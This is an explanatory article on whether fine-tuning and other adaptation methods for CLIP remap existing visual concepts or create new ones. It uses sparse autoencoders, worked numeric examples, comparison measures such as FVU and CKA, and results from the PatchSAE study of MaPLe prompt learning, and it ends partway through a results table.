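# Whether fine-tuning and adaptation of vision models remaps concepts or creates new ones

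## CLIP, the ways of adapting it, and sparse dictionaries

Adaptation adjusts a pretrained model to a particular task, and it is the usual way to build a working computer vision system. A developer takes a model that someone else trained on a very large collection of images and changes it to, for example, sort satellite photographs or tell one make of car from another. The best-known form is fine-tuning, which continues training the model's own weights. Forms that need less compute leave those weights unchanged.

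Adaptation could improve a model's performance on a task in two ways. The pretrained model may already have internal signals for the relevant visual concepts (stripes, a dog's nose, a watery background), which adaptation only connects to the right answers. Or adaptation may create signals for concepts that the pretrained model lacked. Researchers try to tell these apart by breaking a model's internal activity into a long list of candidate concepts and comparing activity on that list before and after adaptation. Much of this work is on one model, CLIP.

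### How CLIP classifies an image

OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of N image-text pairs, then adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones.

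The score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes it through the text encoder. The result is the class vector wᵢ for class i. The image encoder supplies the image embedding f, and the probability of class i is

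p(i | image) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f)/τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. No labelled images from the task are necessary, which is why people call this zero-shot classification. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories. It did much worse on satellite images, lymph node tumours and counting objects, and weak spots like these are a large part of the reason for adapting it.

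Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder here generates the weights of a linear classifier. Once it has produced the class vectors, it is no longer needed. So with τ fixed, adapting CLIP can change its prediction only by changing f or the class vectors.

Most of the adaptation studies use the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. As Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, this network cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and turns each into a vector, called a patch token. It also adds a learned vector, called the class token. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to its input, and the running total for each token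 is called the residual stream. At the end, a linear projection turns the class token into f.

The common ViT-B/16 version has twelve layers. It represents an image as 14 × 14 patch tokens and one class token, each a list of 768 numbers. The model's "activations" on an image are these numbers at a chosen layer.

### What each kind of adaptation trains

The simplest method, a linear probe, discards the text encoder, freezes the image encoder, and trains a new classifier row for each class on the image embeddings. To evaluate CLIP's image embeddings, Radford and colleagues chose probes over fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and so can "potentially mask failures" of pretraining. Because a probe leaves the embedding unchanged, its success shows that the embedding already contained the information the task needs.

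*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp, which freezes both encoders, leaving the image embeddings unchanged, and trains only the text prompt. It replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors that need not correspond to any real words. By default, CoOp uses sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each, shared across classes, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers. With sixteen training images per class, CoOp improved accuracy over handwritten prompts by an average of about 15 points across eleven datasets, and by more than 45 points on the satellite dataset EuroSAT.

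*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds learned prompts to both of CLIP's encoders. It inserts two extra tokens at each of the first nine layers of the text encoder and uses a trained linear map to derive matching tokens for the image encoder. Everything else stays frozen. The image embedding still changes, because attention mixes the extra tokens with the patch tokens and the class token. An adapted model can therefore have different activations even when the weights of its image encoder are unchanged.

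An adapter is a small trainable network attached to a frozen model. In the version that Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021) proposed in *CLIP-Adapter*, it sits after the encoder and blends its output with the original embedding:

f* = α·A(f) + (1 − α)·f

Here A is two linear layers with a bottleneck between them, and α sets how much of the result comes from A. The default variant leaves the class vectors unchanged. It also leaves the image encoder's layers and residual stream unchanged, because the adapter comes after them.

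Low-rank updates do reach inside. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked with language models, where they froze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trained an addition to it, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 2, training adjusts 3,072 numbers instead of the 589,824 in full training. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and afterwards one can add BA to W₀. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) applied the method to CLIP in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* and reported substantial improvements over prompt and adapter methods on eleven datasets. The rank limit applies to the change in each matrix, not to the change in activations, which can build up from layer to layer.

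Full fine-tuning continues training all the image encoder's weights, which makes it the most flexible option and the riskiest with little data. Khattak and colleagues warn that it degrades the match between images and text that CLIP learned in pretraining, and Gao and colleagues expect it to overfit with only a few images per class. Both teams were arguing for methods that train fewer parameters.

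| Adaptation | What it trains | Activations inside the image encoder | Image embedding used for scoring | Class vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | New classifier rows | Same | Same | Replaced |
| CoOp | Text prompt vectors | Same | Same | Changed |
| CLIP-Adapter (default) | Small network after the encoder | Same | Changed | Same |
| MaPLe | Prompts in both encoders and the map between them | Changed | Changed | Changed |
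| Low-rank updates in the image encoder | Additions BA to chosen weight matrices | Changed | Changed | Changed only if the text encoder gets updates too |
| Full fine-tuning | All image encoder weights | Changed | Changed | Depends on the training recipe |

The methods in the top three rows cannot, by construction, create new concepts inside the image encoder. The bottom three might, and checking whether they do requires some way to read the activations.

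### Sparse autoencoders

Treating each of the 768 numbers as a neuron that detects one thing often fails, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an older vision model, Inception v1, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes CLIP neurons that fire for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

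The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share them. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* observes that concepts could also be orthogonal to one another, without superposition, and still not line up with individual neurons. Either way, finding a concept means looking for a direction in activation space, which will generally involve many neurons.

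A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It takes an activation vector z and rebuilds it from a few active units out of many. The units are called latents. In its basic form the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_enc(z − b))

ẑ = W_dec h + b

The encoder W_enc gives each latent j an activation strength hⱼ, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction dⱼ for each latent. The reconstruction ẑ is thus b plus the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. Training minimises

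‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that a latent stays silent unless it helps, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. A Top-K autoencoder gets its sparsity more directly: it keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the others to zero. The full set of directions is the dictionary. (A dictionary can also consist of CLIP's own embeddings of ordinary words, since CLIP places text and images in one space.)

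The dictionaries are large. PatchSAE, which Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, has 49,152 latents for a 768-dimensional activation, or 64 per dimension. They trained it on the residual stream after the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers, using every token of ImageNet images. The number of latents active at once varies widely between autoencoders. Pach and colleagues set a limit of 20, whereas Joseph and colleagues, using a ReLU autoencoder, counted between 300 and 700 on a typical patch token.

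Latents are unlabeled after training, so researchers work out what one responds to by running a large set of images through the model and looking at what the images that activate it most have in common. Lim and colleagues found latents for hens, yellow and nets, and one that fires when the text MILK appears in the image. Because their autoencoder works on patch tokens, they could also show where in an image a latent fires, such as the hen latent firing on the hen.

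Pach and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder latents by scoring each unit on how similar the images that activate it are, as judged by a separate vision model. Across several layers of CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent of an autoencoder with the same number of units scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many units, the best score was 1.00. This somewhat overstates the advantage of large dictionaries, since the best of many units tends to beat the best of few, but the comparison at equal size avoids that problem. People asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept agreed with the score 79% of the time.

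### What a dictionary can miss

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly, and what they lose can matter. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with PatchSAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network as usual, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. The reconstructions therefore keep most, but not all, of what CLIP uses for this task. A concept that is lost has no latent, so a researcher who later finds it in an adapted model could easily mistake it for a new one.

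The latents may also fail to match concepts one to one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three known faults. Splitting spreads one concept over several latents. Absorption makes a general latent fail to activate on cases that more specific latents have taken over. Composition merges concepts that tend to occur together. The images that activate a latent most strongly can hide these faults, because a latent may accompany a concept without encoding it. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better on ordinary images but tended to do worse on this stricter test, so adding latents does not necessarily give a better account of the model.

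Autoencoders can also learn different dictionaries from one training run to the next, because they start from random weights and the loss function does not determine a unique dictionary. If the activations carry information about striped bellies, for example, one run may learn a single latent for striped bellies, while another may learn one latent for stripes and one for bellies, at nearly the same loss. Both dictionaries describe the same vision model.

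Training one dictionary on the base model and another on the adapted model, then counting the latents that have no counterpart, can seriously overstate the effect of adaptation. Some latents would have no counterpart even if adaptation had done nothing. A sensible control is to train two dictionaries on the base model from different random starts and measure how much they disagree. Alternatively, a fixed-dictionary test trains a single dictionary on the base model and applies it to both models. This removes the noise between runs, but it can describe the adapted model only in terms of directions learned from the base model.

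### Why the answer matters to a deployer

Lim and colleagues asked, roughly, whether additional class-relevant concepts become active when adaptation improves a vision model, or whether much the same concepts become tied to different classes. They concluded that existing concepts explain most of the gain from prompt learning. That leaves open whether the same is true of methods that change the encoder's weights.

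When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP on ImageNet, accuracy there rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven collections of differently sourced images fell slightly, with a drop of 4.7 points on artistic renditions. They asked whether the gain came from exploiting spurious correlations and had no confident answer. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the losses came from new connections between existing concepts and the classes. Someone deploying an adapted model therefore can't rely on target-task accuracy alone, or assume the model is safe because adaptation added no new concepts.

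An adapted model would be much easier to check if adaptation only reuses concepts, because a single catalogue of the base model's latents would serve for every version adapted from it. The deployer would then have to find out which latents now count for which class. This could reveal that a bird classifier relies on the background, and suppressing selected latents may help correct it. Joseph and colleagues used such suppression to improve results on Waterbirds, a dataset built around misleading land and water backgrounds. If adaptation creates concepts, the deployer would be checking the adapted model against a catalogue that leaves them out.

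## What counts as remapping, reweighting, rotating or creating a concept

CLIP chooses a class by comparing dot products. This makes it possible to write each class's score as a sum with one term per latent, and then to ask which part of the sum adaptation has changed. Suppose an autoencoder works on the image embedding f. It rebuilds f as an offset b plus each latent's direction dⱼ times its strength hⱼ, and it leaves a residual e that it fails to reconstruct. The score of class i is then

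sᵢ = f · wᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ (dⱼ · wᵢ) + b · wᵢ + e · wᵢ

Here dⱼ · wᵢ is how much latent j counts for class i, or against it if the product is negative. The offset term is the same for every image. (CLIP also divides by the length of f, but this scales all the scores on an image equally and doesn't affect which class wins.)

The sum is exact only for an autoencoder applied to the embedding itself. PatchSAE works on the output of layer 11, so layer 12 and the final projection come between its latents and the score. The new "mappings" from concepts to classes that Lim and colleagues describe therefore cover everything after layer 11, including the class vectors.

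### Four kinds of change, and loss

- Remapping changes dⱼ · wᵢ, the amount a latent counts for or against a class, while hⱼ stays the same. A linear probe or CoOp can do only this, since neither alters the image embedding.
- Reweighting changes hⱼ, while the direction dⱼ stays the same.
- Rotation moves a concept to a different direction. A latent along the new direction would fire on the same images, at the same strengths, as the old latent did.
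- A new concept is information about the image that could not be read from the same layer of the base model. If one keeps using the base model's dictionary, it may show up only in the residual.
- Loss is the reverse: information that could be read from the base model's layer can no longer be read from the same layer after adaptation.

A latent that fires more weakly after adaptation has been reweighted, and it counts as lost only if the information is gone. Examining the adapted model alone won't reveal either change. In the fine-tuned language model studied in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), eight of the 20 latents whose activation shifted most had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the tuned model's 20 most active latents.

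### A worked example

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates adaptation with a fire truck that CLIP mistakes for a pickup truck. A two-dimensional version with invented numbers shows how the kinds of change differ. Red paint has the direction (1, 0) and ladder has the direction (0, 1). With no offset or residual, the photograph's embedding is (3, 1), meaning a lot of red paint and a little ladder.

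| | Image | Pickup vector | Fire truck vector | Pickup score | Fire truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Reweighting | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Remapping | (3, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Rotation by 90° | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In the base model, the fire truck score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the pickup score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3.0, so the model outputs "pickup". Reweighting corrects this by weakening red paint and strengthening ladder in the embedding. Remapping leaves the embedding unchanged and corrects the output by making ladders count against pickups. Both produce the right answer, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

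Rotation turns the embedding and both class vectors together. This leaves every dot product unchanged, so the model makes the same mistake with the same scores, and the training loss doesn't penalize the rotation. But the old dictionary, whose ReLU sets negative values to zero, now encodes the embedding (−1, 3) as (0, 3). Its activation for red paint drops to zero and its activation for the ladder triples, although the model has the same information as before.

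The boundary between rotation and remapping is partly a matter of convention. If the embedding turns 90 degrees and the class vectors stay fixed, the scores become −1.0 for pickup and 1.8 for fire truck. Turning the class vectors 90 degrees the other way instead gives the same scores, because only the movement of the embedding relative to the class vectors affects the prediction.

A gain can't always be divided between reweighting and remapping. Reweighting alone lowers the pickup score by 1.0, and remapping alone lowers it by 2.0. Together they lower it by 3.4, from 3.0 to −0.4, because the strengthened ladder latent multiplies a more negative weight. For a method such as MaPLe, which changes both the embedding and the class vectors, the share of the gain due to remapping therefore depends on how one assigns the combined effect, such as the extra 0.4 in this example.

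For an example of a new concept, imagine a second photograph, of a red pickup carrying a ladder, which the base model also embeds at (3, 1). No method that uses only the embedding can distinguish the two photographs. Suppose adaptation adds a third dimension that responds to siren lights, so that the fire truck becomes (3, 1, 2) and the pickup (3, 1, 0). The model now has a new concept. Adaptation could also have put the same information in an old direction, by moving the fire truck to (3, 2) and leaving the pickup at (3, 1). The old dictionary would then reconstruct both embeddings perfectly and show a stronger ladder latent for the fire truck, which looks like reweighting. But the model would still have gained a new concept, without a new latent, because its embeddings would now distinguish the two photographs.

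### What the base model already contains

The definition of a new concept depends on what "could be read" means. It can't just mean mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, however complicated the decoding. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reject that measure for comparing networks because every layer of a fully invertible network determines the input exactly, and so has the same mutual information with every other layer. By that standard, no concept in such a network would ever be new. CLIP isn't invertible, but its tokens have a good deal of room for information about the input, since each has 768 numbers, as many as the patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours that it represents.

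A more useful standard is linear readability, which means that a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, compared with a threshold, can detect the concept. This standard suits the final embedding because a class vector is a linear readout and can use only what is linearly readable. It is stricter inside the network, where later layers can carry out more complicated operations. The readout must also work on images that weren't used to fit it, because a weighted sum can usually fit any labels when there are fewer images than dimensions.

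Comparing only the same layer in the base and adapted models could make a concept that has moved between layers look new. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked latents across the layers of a small vision transformer while it learned ImageNet from scratch. Early in training, the layer where a feature was most detectable moved earlier for many features, by an average of about two and a half layers where the effect was strongest. Movement towards deeper layers never involved more than about 4% of features. Fine-tuning may behave differently from training from scratch. But if it also moves concepts to earlier layers, a concept that is new at layer 8 of the adapted model could already have been present at layer 10 of the base model, and so would not be new to the model as a whole.

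### Hard cases

Adaptation might produce a latent that fires only on things that are red and have a ladder. If the base model marks each property as present (1) or absent (0), a weighted sum can already detect the combination, because the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 only when both properties are present. No weighted sum can detect things that have exactly one of the two properties, because the cases that qualify, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average as the cases that don't, (0, 0) and (1, 1). By the linear standard, a latent for exactly one property is therefore a new concept, even though it is easy to work out from the two old values. If the base model instead records how strongly each property is present, a linear test can fail even for "red and has a ladder". The point (1, 1) has both properties, but it lies inside the triangle formed by (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), which don't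 have both, so no straight line can separate it from them.

I think it is sensible to state which standard one is using and to count combinations of existing concepts separately. Such combinations seem to be common in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of one trained on the language model GPT-2. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four more basic ones on average, and these had recognisable meanings of their own. So a latent that appears only after adaptation may be a combination of familiar concepts.

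A finer split is easier to misread, because it may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Suppose the base dictionary has one latent for trucks, and a dictionary trained on the adapted model has separate latents for fire trucks and delivery trucks. The model may have learned the distinction during adaptation, or it may have always made it while the first dictionary grouped the two together. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared small and large autoencoders on the same activations. Some latents in the larger one carried information missing from the smaller one, while the rest represented information the smaller one already had, but more sparsely. They call the first kind "novel features", although the model already had these features and only the dictionary lacked them.

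The third case is a concept that is present in the base model but too weak for its dictionary to include, which the autoencoder's loss function makes almost inevitable. Suppose a concept has strength m along a direction that overlaps with no other. If its latent fires at strength h, the loss from this concept is (m − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = m − λ/2, or at h = 0 if m is below λ/2. If adaptation raises the concept's strength from just below λ/2 to several times above it, a new dictionary will probably include the concept, and it will look newly created even though it is only reweighted by the definitions above.

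Rarity has a similar effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents to find them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations have correlations that this experiment left out, so the percentages don't carry over to CLIP, but the results still suggest that a concept's absence from the base dictionary is weak evidence of its absence from the base model. Both dictionaries should therefore be trained on the same images. Otherwise, a collection full of fire trucks could add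 a siren latent to the second dictionary without any change in the model.

### Why the span of the dictionary proves nothing

Even if the change in the embedding lies in the span of the old dictionary, meaning that some weighted sum of the old directions equals it, adaptation may have done more than recombine old concepts.

Morelli and colleagues describe their own fine-tuning method in roughly these terms. They add a penalty,

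‖Δf − W_dec Δh‖²

where Δf is the change in the embedding and Δh the change in the latents' strengths. They present it as suppressing the part of Δf that lies outside the decoder's span. But their dictionary for ViT-B/16 has 2,048 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. Any 512 independent directions already span that space, and a trained dictionary of this size will almost certainly contain them. There is then no part outside the span. New concepts, rotations and pure noise all lie inside it.

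Requiring positive strengths doesn't help. If we add a third direction, (−1, −1), to the worked example and call it snow, the rotated fire truck (−1, 3) is exactly one unit of snow plus four units of ladder. The reconstruction is perfect, but it represents a red fire truck using snow and ladder, with no red.

The penalty is meaningful because the autoencoder is sparse. It uses only 16 latents per image, so each reconstruction lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional space, and an arbitrary vector will usually lie outside all the available subspaces. Good reconstruction from a few old latents is therefore informative, even though membership in the span of all the old latents is not.

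It is still not proof. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations while keeping its directions fixed at random values. With about 160 latents active at a time, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder. When the directions could move slightly from their random starting points, the figure rose to 79%. The 58% isn't the chance level for a fixed-dictionary test, because these autoencoders could learn which latents to use, while that test retrains nothing. But a middling score is hard to interpret without a random dictionary for comparison.

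### Fixed and independent dictionaries

Järve and colleagues explain the two available tests, using two stages of one model's training in place of a base model and an adapted one. In the fixed-dictionary test, they rank images by how strongly a latent activates at each stage, then correlate the two rankings. In the independent-dictionary test, they train a separate autoencoder at each stage. For a given latent in the first dictionary, they then look for the latent in the second with the most similar image ranking.

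A high score on the fixed-dictionary test is good evidence that the old direction still picks out the same images. A low score is ambiguous because, as Järve and colleagues point out, the concept may have disappeared, shifted, rotated or split into several parts. In the worked example, red paint reads zero on the old latent after the rotation because that latent now points in the wrong direction.

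Independent dictionaries can handle that example. An autoencoder trained on the rotated embeddings could learn the directions (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its latents would rank images in the same order as the old red paint and ladder latents. The comparison uses only the rankings, so the directions don't have to agree. But both autoencoders must have learned the concept and divided it up in the same way. Järve and colleagues balance these weaknesses by taking the higher of the two scores. This is a reasonable way to find surviving concepts, but it is biased towards finding them, because the best match among hundreds of candidates will be fairly good by chance.

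To look for new concepts, researchers can run the tests in reverse, searching the base model for each of the adapted model's latents. A match shows that the concept is probably old, but a failure to match still doesn't show that it is new. The concept may have been rotated, split across several latents, too faint to detect, or missed by chance in training. Later methods try to resolve this ambiguity by using probes or a single dictionary for both models.

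The random start of training can strongly affect which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs of a 131,000-latent autoencoder on a language model shared just 30% of their latents, even though the runs differed only in their random start.

Better training may reduce instability between runs. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, reports a score of about 0.80 for Top-K autoencoders on language model activations. That score measures the average similarity of matched latents, so it isn't directly comparable with a 30% share. Still, the paper seems to disagree with Paulo and Belrose, who found Top-K autoencoders less stable than ReLU ones. Instability also affects vision models, where *Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats it as a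 central obstacle to extracting concepts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial explanation. In language models, the latents that reappear from run to run account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones contribute little individually, but together they reflect small groups of dimensions that do recur, which each run divides up differently. If the same holds for CLIP, a group of dimensions with no counterpart in the base model would be more reliable evidence that adaptation created a concept than a single unmatched latent.

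### FVU, feature overlap and CKA

Many comparisons reduce all this to one of three numbers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = Σ ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ ‖z − z̄‖²

where each sum runs over the images and z̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than predicting the average. It can also go higher, as it does on fully fine-tuned CLIP. Suppose the worked example has two photographs, at (3, 1) and (1, 3). The old dictionary reconstructs both perfectly, so FVU is 0. After the 90-degree rotation, the errors add up to 10 and the variance term to 4, which gives an FVU of 2.5 with no information gained or lost. FVU can also rise if adaptation adds the same constant to every embedding, which tells the model nothing about any image. And because it is an average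 dominated by large variations, a faint new concept hardly moves it.

Feature overlap is the share of active latents that are active both before and after adaptation on the same image. Its value depends on the denominator. If 16 latents are active before and 16 after, with 8 in common, the overlap is 50% of the original latents but 33% of all those active at either time. The measure leaves out activation strength, so it misses reweighting that doesn't switch a latent on or off. It can also exaggerate small changes, since in a Top-16 autoencoder a slight change in activations can replace the 16th strongest latent with the 17th. In the rotation example, the overlap is 50%, and the only latent that stays active, ladder, now responds to red paint.

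Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, needs no dictionary. Put the base model's activations in a matrix X and the adapted model's in a matrix Y, with one row per image, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA measures whether images that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It equals 1 when the activations differ only by a rotation or reflection and a uniform change of scale, which makes it a useful companion to FVU: a high FVU with a CKA near 1 suggests that the representation has mostly just turned.

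However, CKA weights each direction by its variance. If a model has two uncorrelated directions of equal variance, adding a third, unrelated direction with a tenth of that variance lowers CKA only to 0.998, even though the new direction might determine which class the model predicts. Tripling the strength of one of the original directions lowers CKA to 0.78, even though this adds no new direction. Järve and colleagues also note that even an accurate CKA score doesn't identify which features the two models share.

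| Change | FVU of the base dictionary | Feature overlap | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping | Same | Same | 1 |
| Reweighting | Often similar | Falls if latents switch on or off | Can fall a lot |
| Rotation | Usually rises | Usually falls | 1 |
| New concept in an unused direction | Rises with its variance | May stay the same | Falls with its variance |
| Loss of a concept | Often similar | Falls | Falls with its variance |

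None of the three measures uses the class vectors, so pure remapping leaves them all unchanged, even if it changes the predictions a lot. Morelli and colleagues also define a measure that does use the class vectors, feature-task alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the active latents' directions and the correct class vector, weighted by activation strength. For the fire truck, it is 2.6/4 = 0.65 in the base model and 2.8/4 = 0.70 after reweighting. But turning the fire truck vector to (0.8, 0.6), which is pure remapping, also raises it, to 0.75. Distinguishing reweighting from remapping therefore requires recording hⱼ and dⱼ · wᵢ separately for each latent.

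## Prompt learning inside the image encoder: the PatchSAE study

MaPLe's prompts leave CLIP's weights frozen, so a dictionary trained on CLIP is probably still useful for describing the adapted model's activations. Lim and colleagues (ICLR 2025) therefore used PatchSAE to compare CLIP with MaPLe on eleven image datasets. Very few latents switched on or off on most of the datasets, which gives some clear support to their conclusion that prompts mostly reuse existing concepts. The results are less clear about whether MaPLe's gain comes from remapping existing latents or from reweighting them.

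### How the study counts concepts

Each image has 197 tokens, and about 149 of PatchSAE's 49,152 latents are active on a typical token. Lim and colleagues also trained autoencoders on layers 2, 5 and 8. On a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top latents at layer 11 responded to the bridge as an object, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The top latents at layer 2 were harder to interpret. The comparison with MaPLe uses only layer 11.

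To get from patches to classes, they check whether latent s is above a threshold of 0.2 on token j of image i. They then add up the results over all the tokens and all the images of class c:

a_c[s] = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(hᵢⱼ[s] > 0.2)

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A petal latent that passes the threshold on 40 patches in each of 50 images gets a count of 2,000. A grass latent that passes it on 120 patches per image gets 6,000. The count therefore depends on how much of the picture a concept covers, as well as on how typical it is of the class.

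### Switching latents off

Before comparing the two models, Lim and colleagues checked that the latents matter to CLIP's predictions. They ran the network on PatchSAE's reconstructions and controlled which latents the reconstructions could use.

ImageNet accuracy was 68.25% without PatchSAE, 64.82% with every latent on, and 0.1% with every latent off. With all latents off, the reconstruction is the same for every image, so the model always gives the same answer, and the expected accuracy across ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.1%.

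For each class, the PatchSAE study ranked the latents by how often they fired on training images and took the top k. As k grew, accuracy rose when only these latents were left on and fell when only these were turned off. Removing the same number of random latents, or of the latents most common across the whole dataset, had much less effect. So the latents that fire most often on a class carry a good deal of the information that CLIP uses to recognise it.

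The choice of mask seems to depend on the image's true class, so masking gives the model information about the answer. If only the latents typical of hens stay on for a photograph of a hen, most of the evidence for other classes disappears. The accuracy with k latents on therefore overstates how well those latents would identify the class without that information. This is less of a problem when comparing CLIP with MaPLe, since both models are given the same information.

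The experiment also can't show that each latent is a concept a person would recognise. Korznikov and colleagues took autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues had trained on a smaller version of CLIP and compared them with untrained ones that had random weights. Among latents that fire on fewer than one image in a thousand, some of the trained ones at layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This is a reason to be cautious about naming latents, though it may matter less for PatchSAE's comparison of models, which relies on the latents that fire most often. Lim and colleagues found that many of PatchSAE's uninterpretable latents fire rarely and weakly.

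### How many latents change

Lim and colleagues used the weights released by MaPLe's developers, with a separate set of prompts for each dataset. They followed the usual test for such methods, which splits a dataset's classes into a "base" half and a "novel" half. The prompts are trained on a few labelled images from each base class and none from the novel classes. Each half is then tested as a separate classification problem.

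For each class, they compared every latent's count in CLIP with its count in MaPLe. They set an upper cut-off using the 50 most active latents and a lower one using the 100 most active, and defined three groups:

- High latents are above the upper cut-off in both models.
- High-to-low latents are above the upper cut-off in CLIP and below the lower one in MaPLe.
- Low-to-high latents are below the lower cut-off in CLIP and above the upper one in MaPLe.

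The table gives the average number of latents per class in each group. Relative gain is the improvement on base classes as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 60% to 80% would be a relative gain of 50%.

| Dataset | High (base) | High-to-low (base) | Low-to-high (base) | Base accuracy, CLIP → MaPLe (%) | Relative gain (%) | Low-to-high (novel) | Novel accuracy, CLIP → MaPLe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
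| StanfordCars | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 53.45 → 56.16 | 5.82 | 0.16 | 66.46 → 60.63 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.72 → 31.19 | 12.10 | 0.03 | 28.09 → 30.07 |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88 → 73.80 | 13.01 | 0.22 | 67.23 → 68.24 |
| Food101 | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.85 → 87.26 | 15.91 | 0.00 | 86.65 → 89.14 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 11.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 68.74 → 77.89 | 29.27 | 0.02 | 72.27 → 76.26 |
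| UCF101 (actions) | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.56 → 81.13 | 43.57 | 0.06 | 68.80 → 71.40 |
| OxfordPets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.41 → 92.04 | 45.44 | 0.16 | 95.26 → 94.99 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12 → 75.17 | 47.03 | 2.02 | 53.44 → 55.62 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61 → 73.07 | 53.08 | 2.30 | 62.42 → 55.77 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.57 → 97.49 | 66.22 | 0.00 | 93.47 → 94.29 |
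| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32 → 88.07 | 72.69 | 0.01 | 69.26 → 68.41 |

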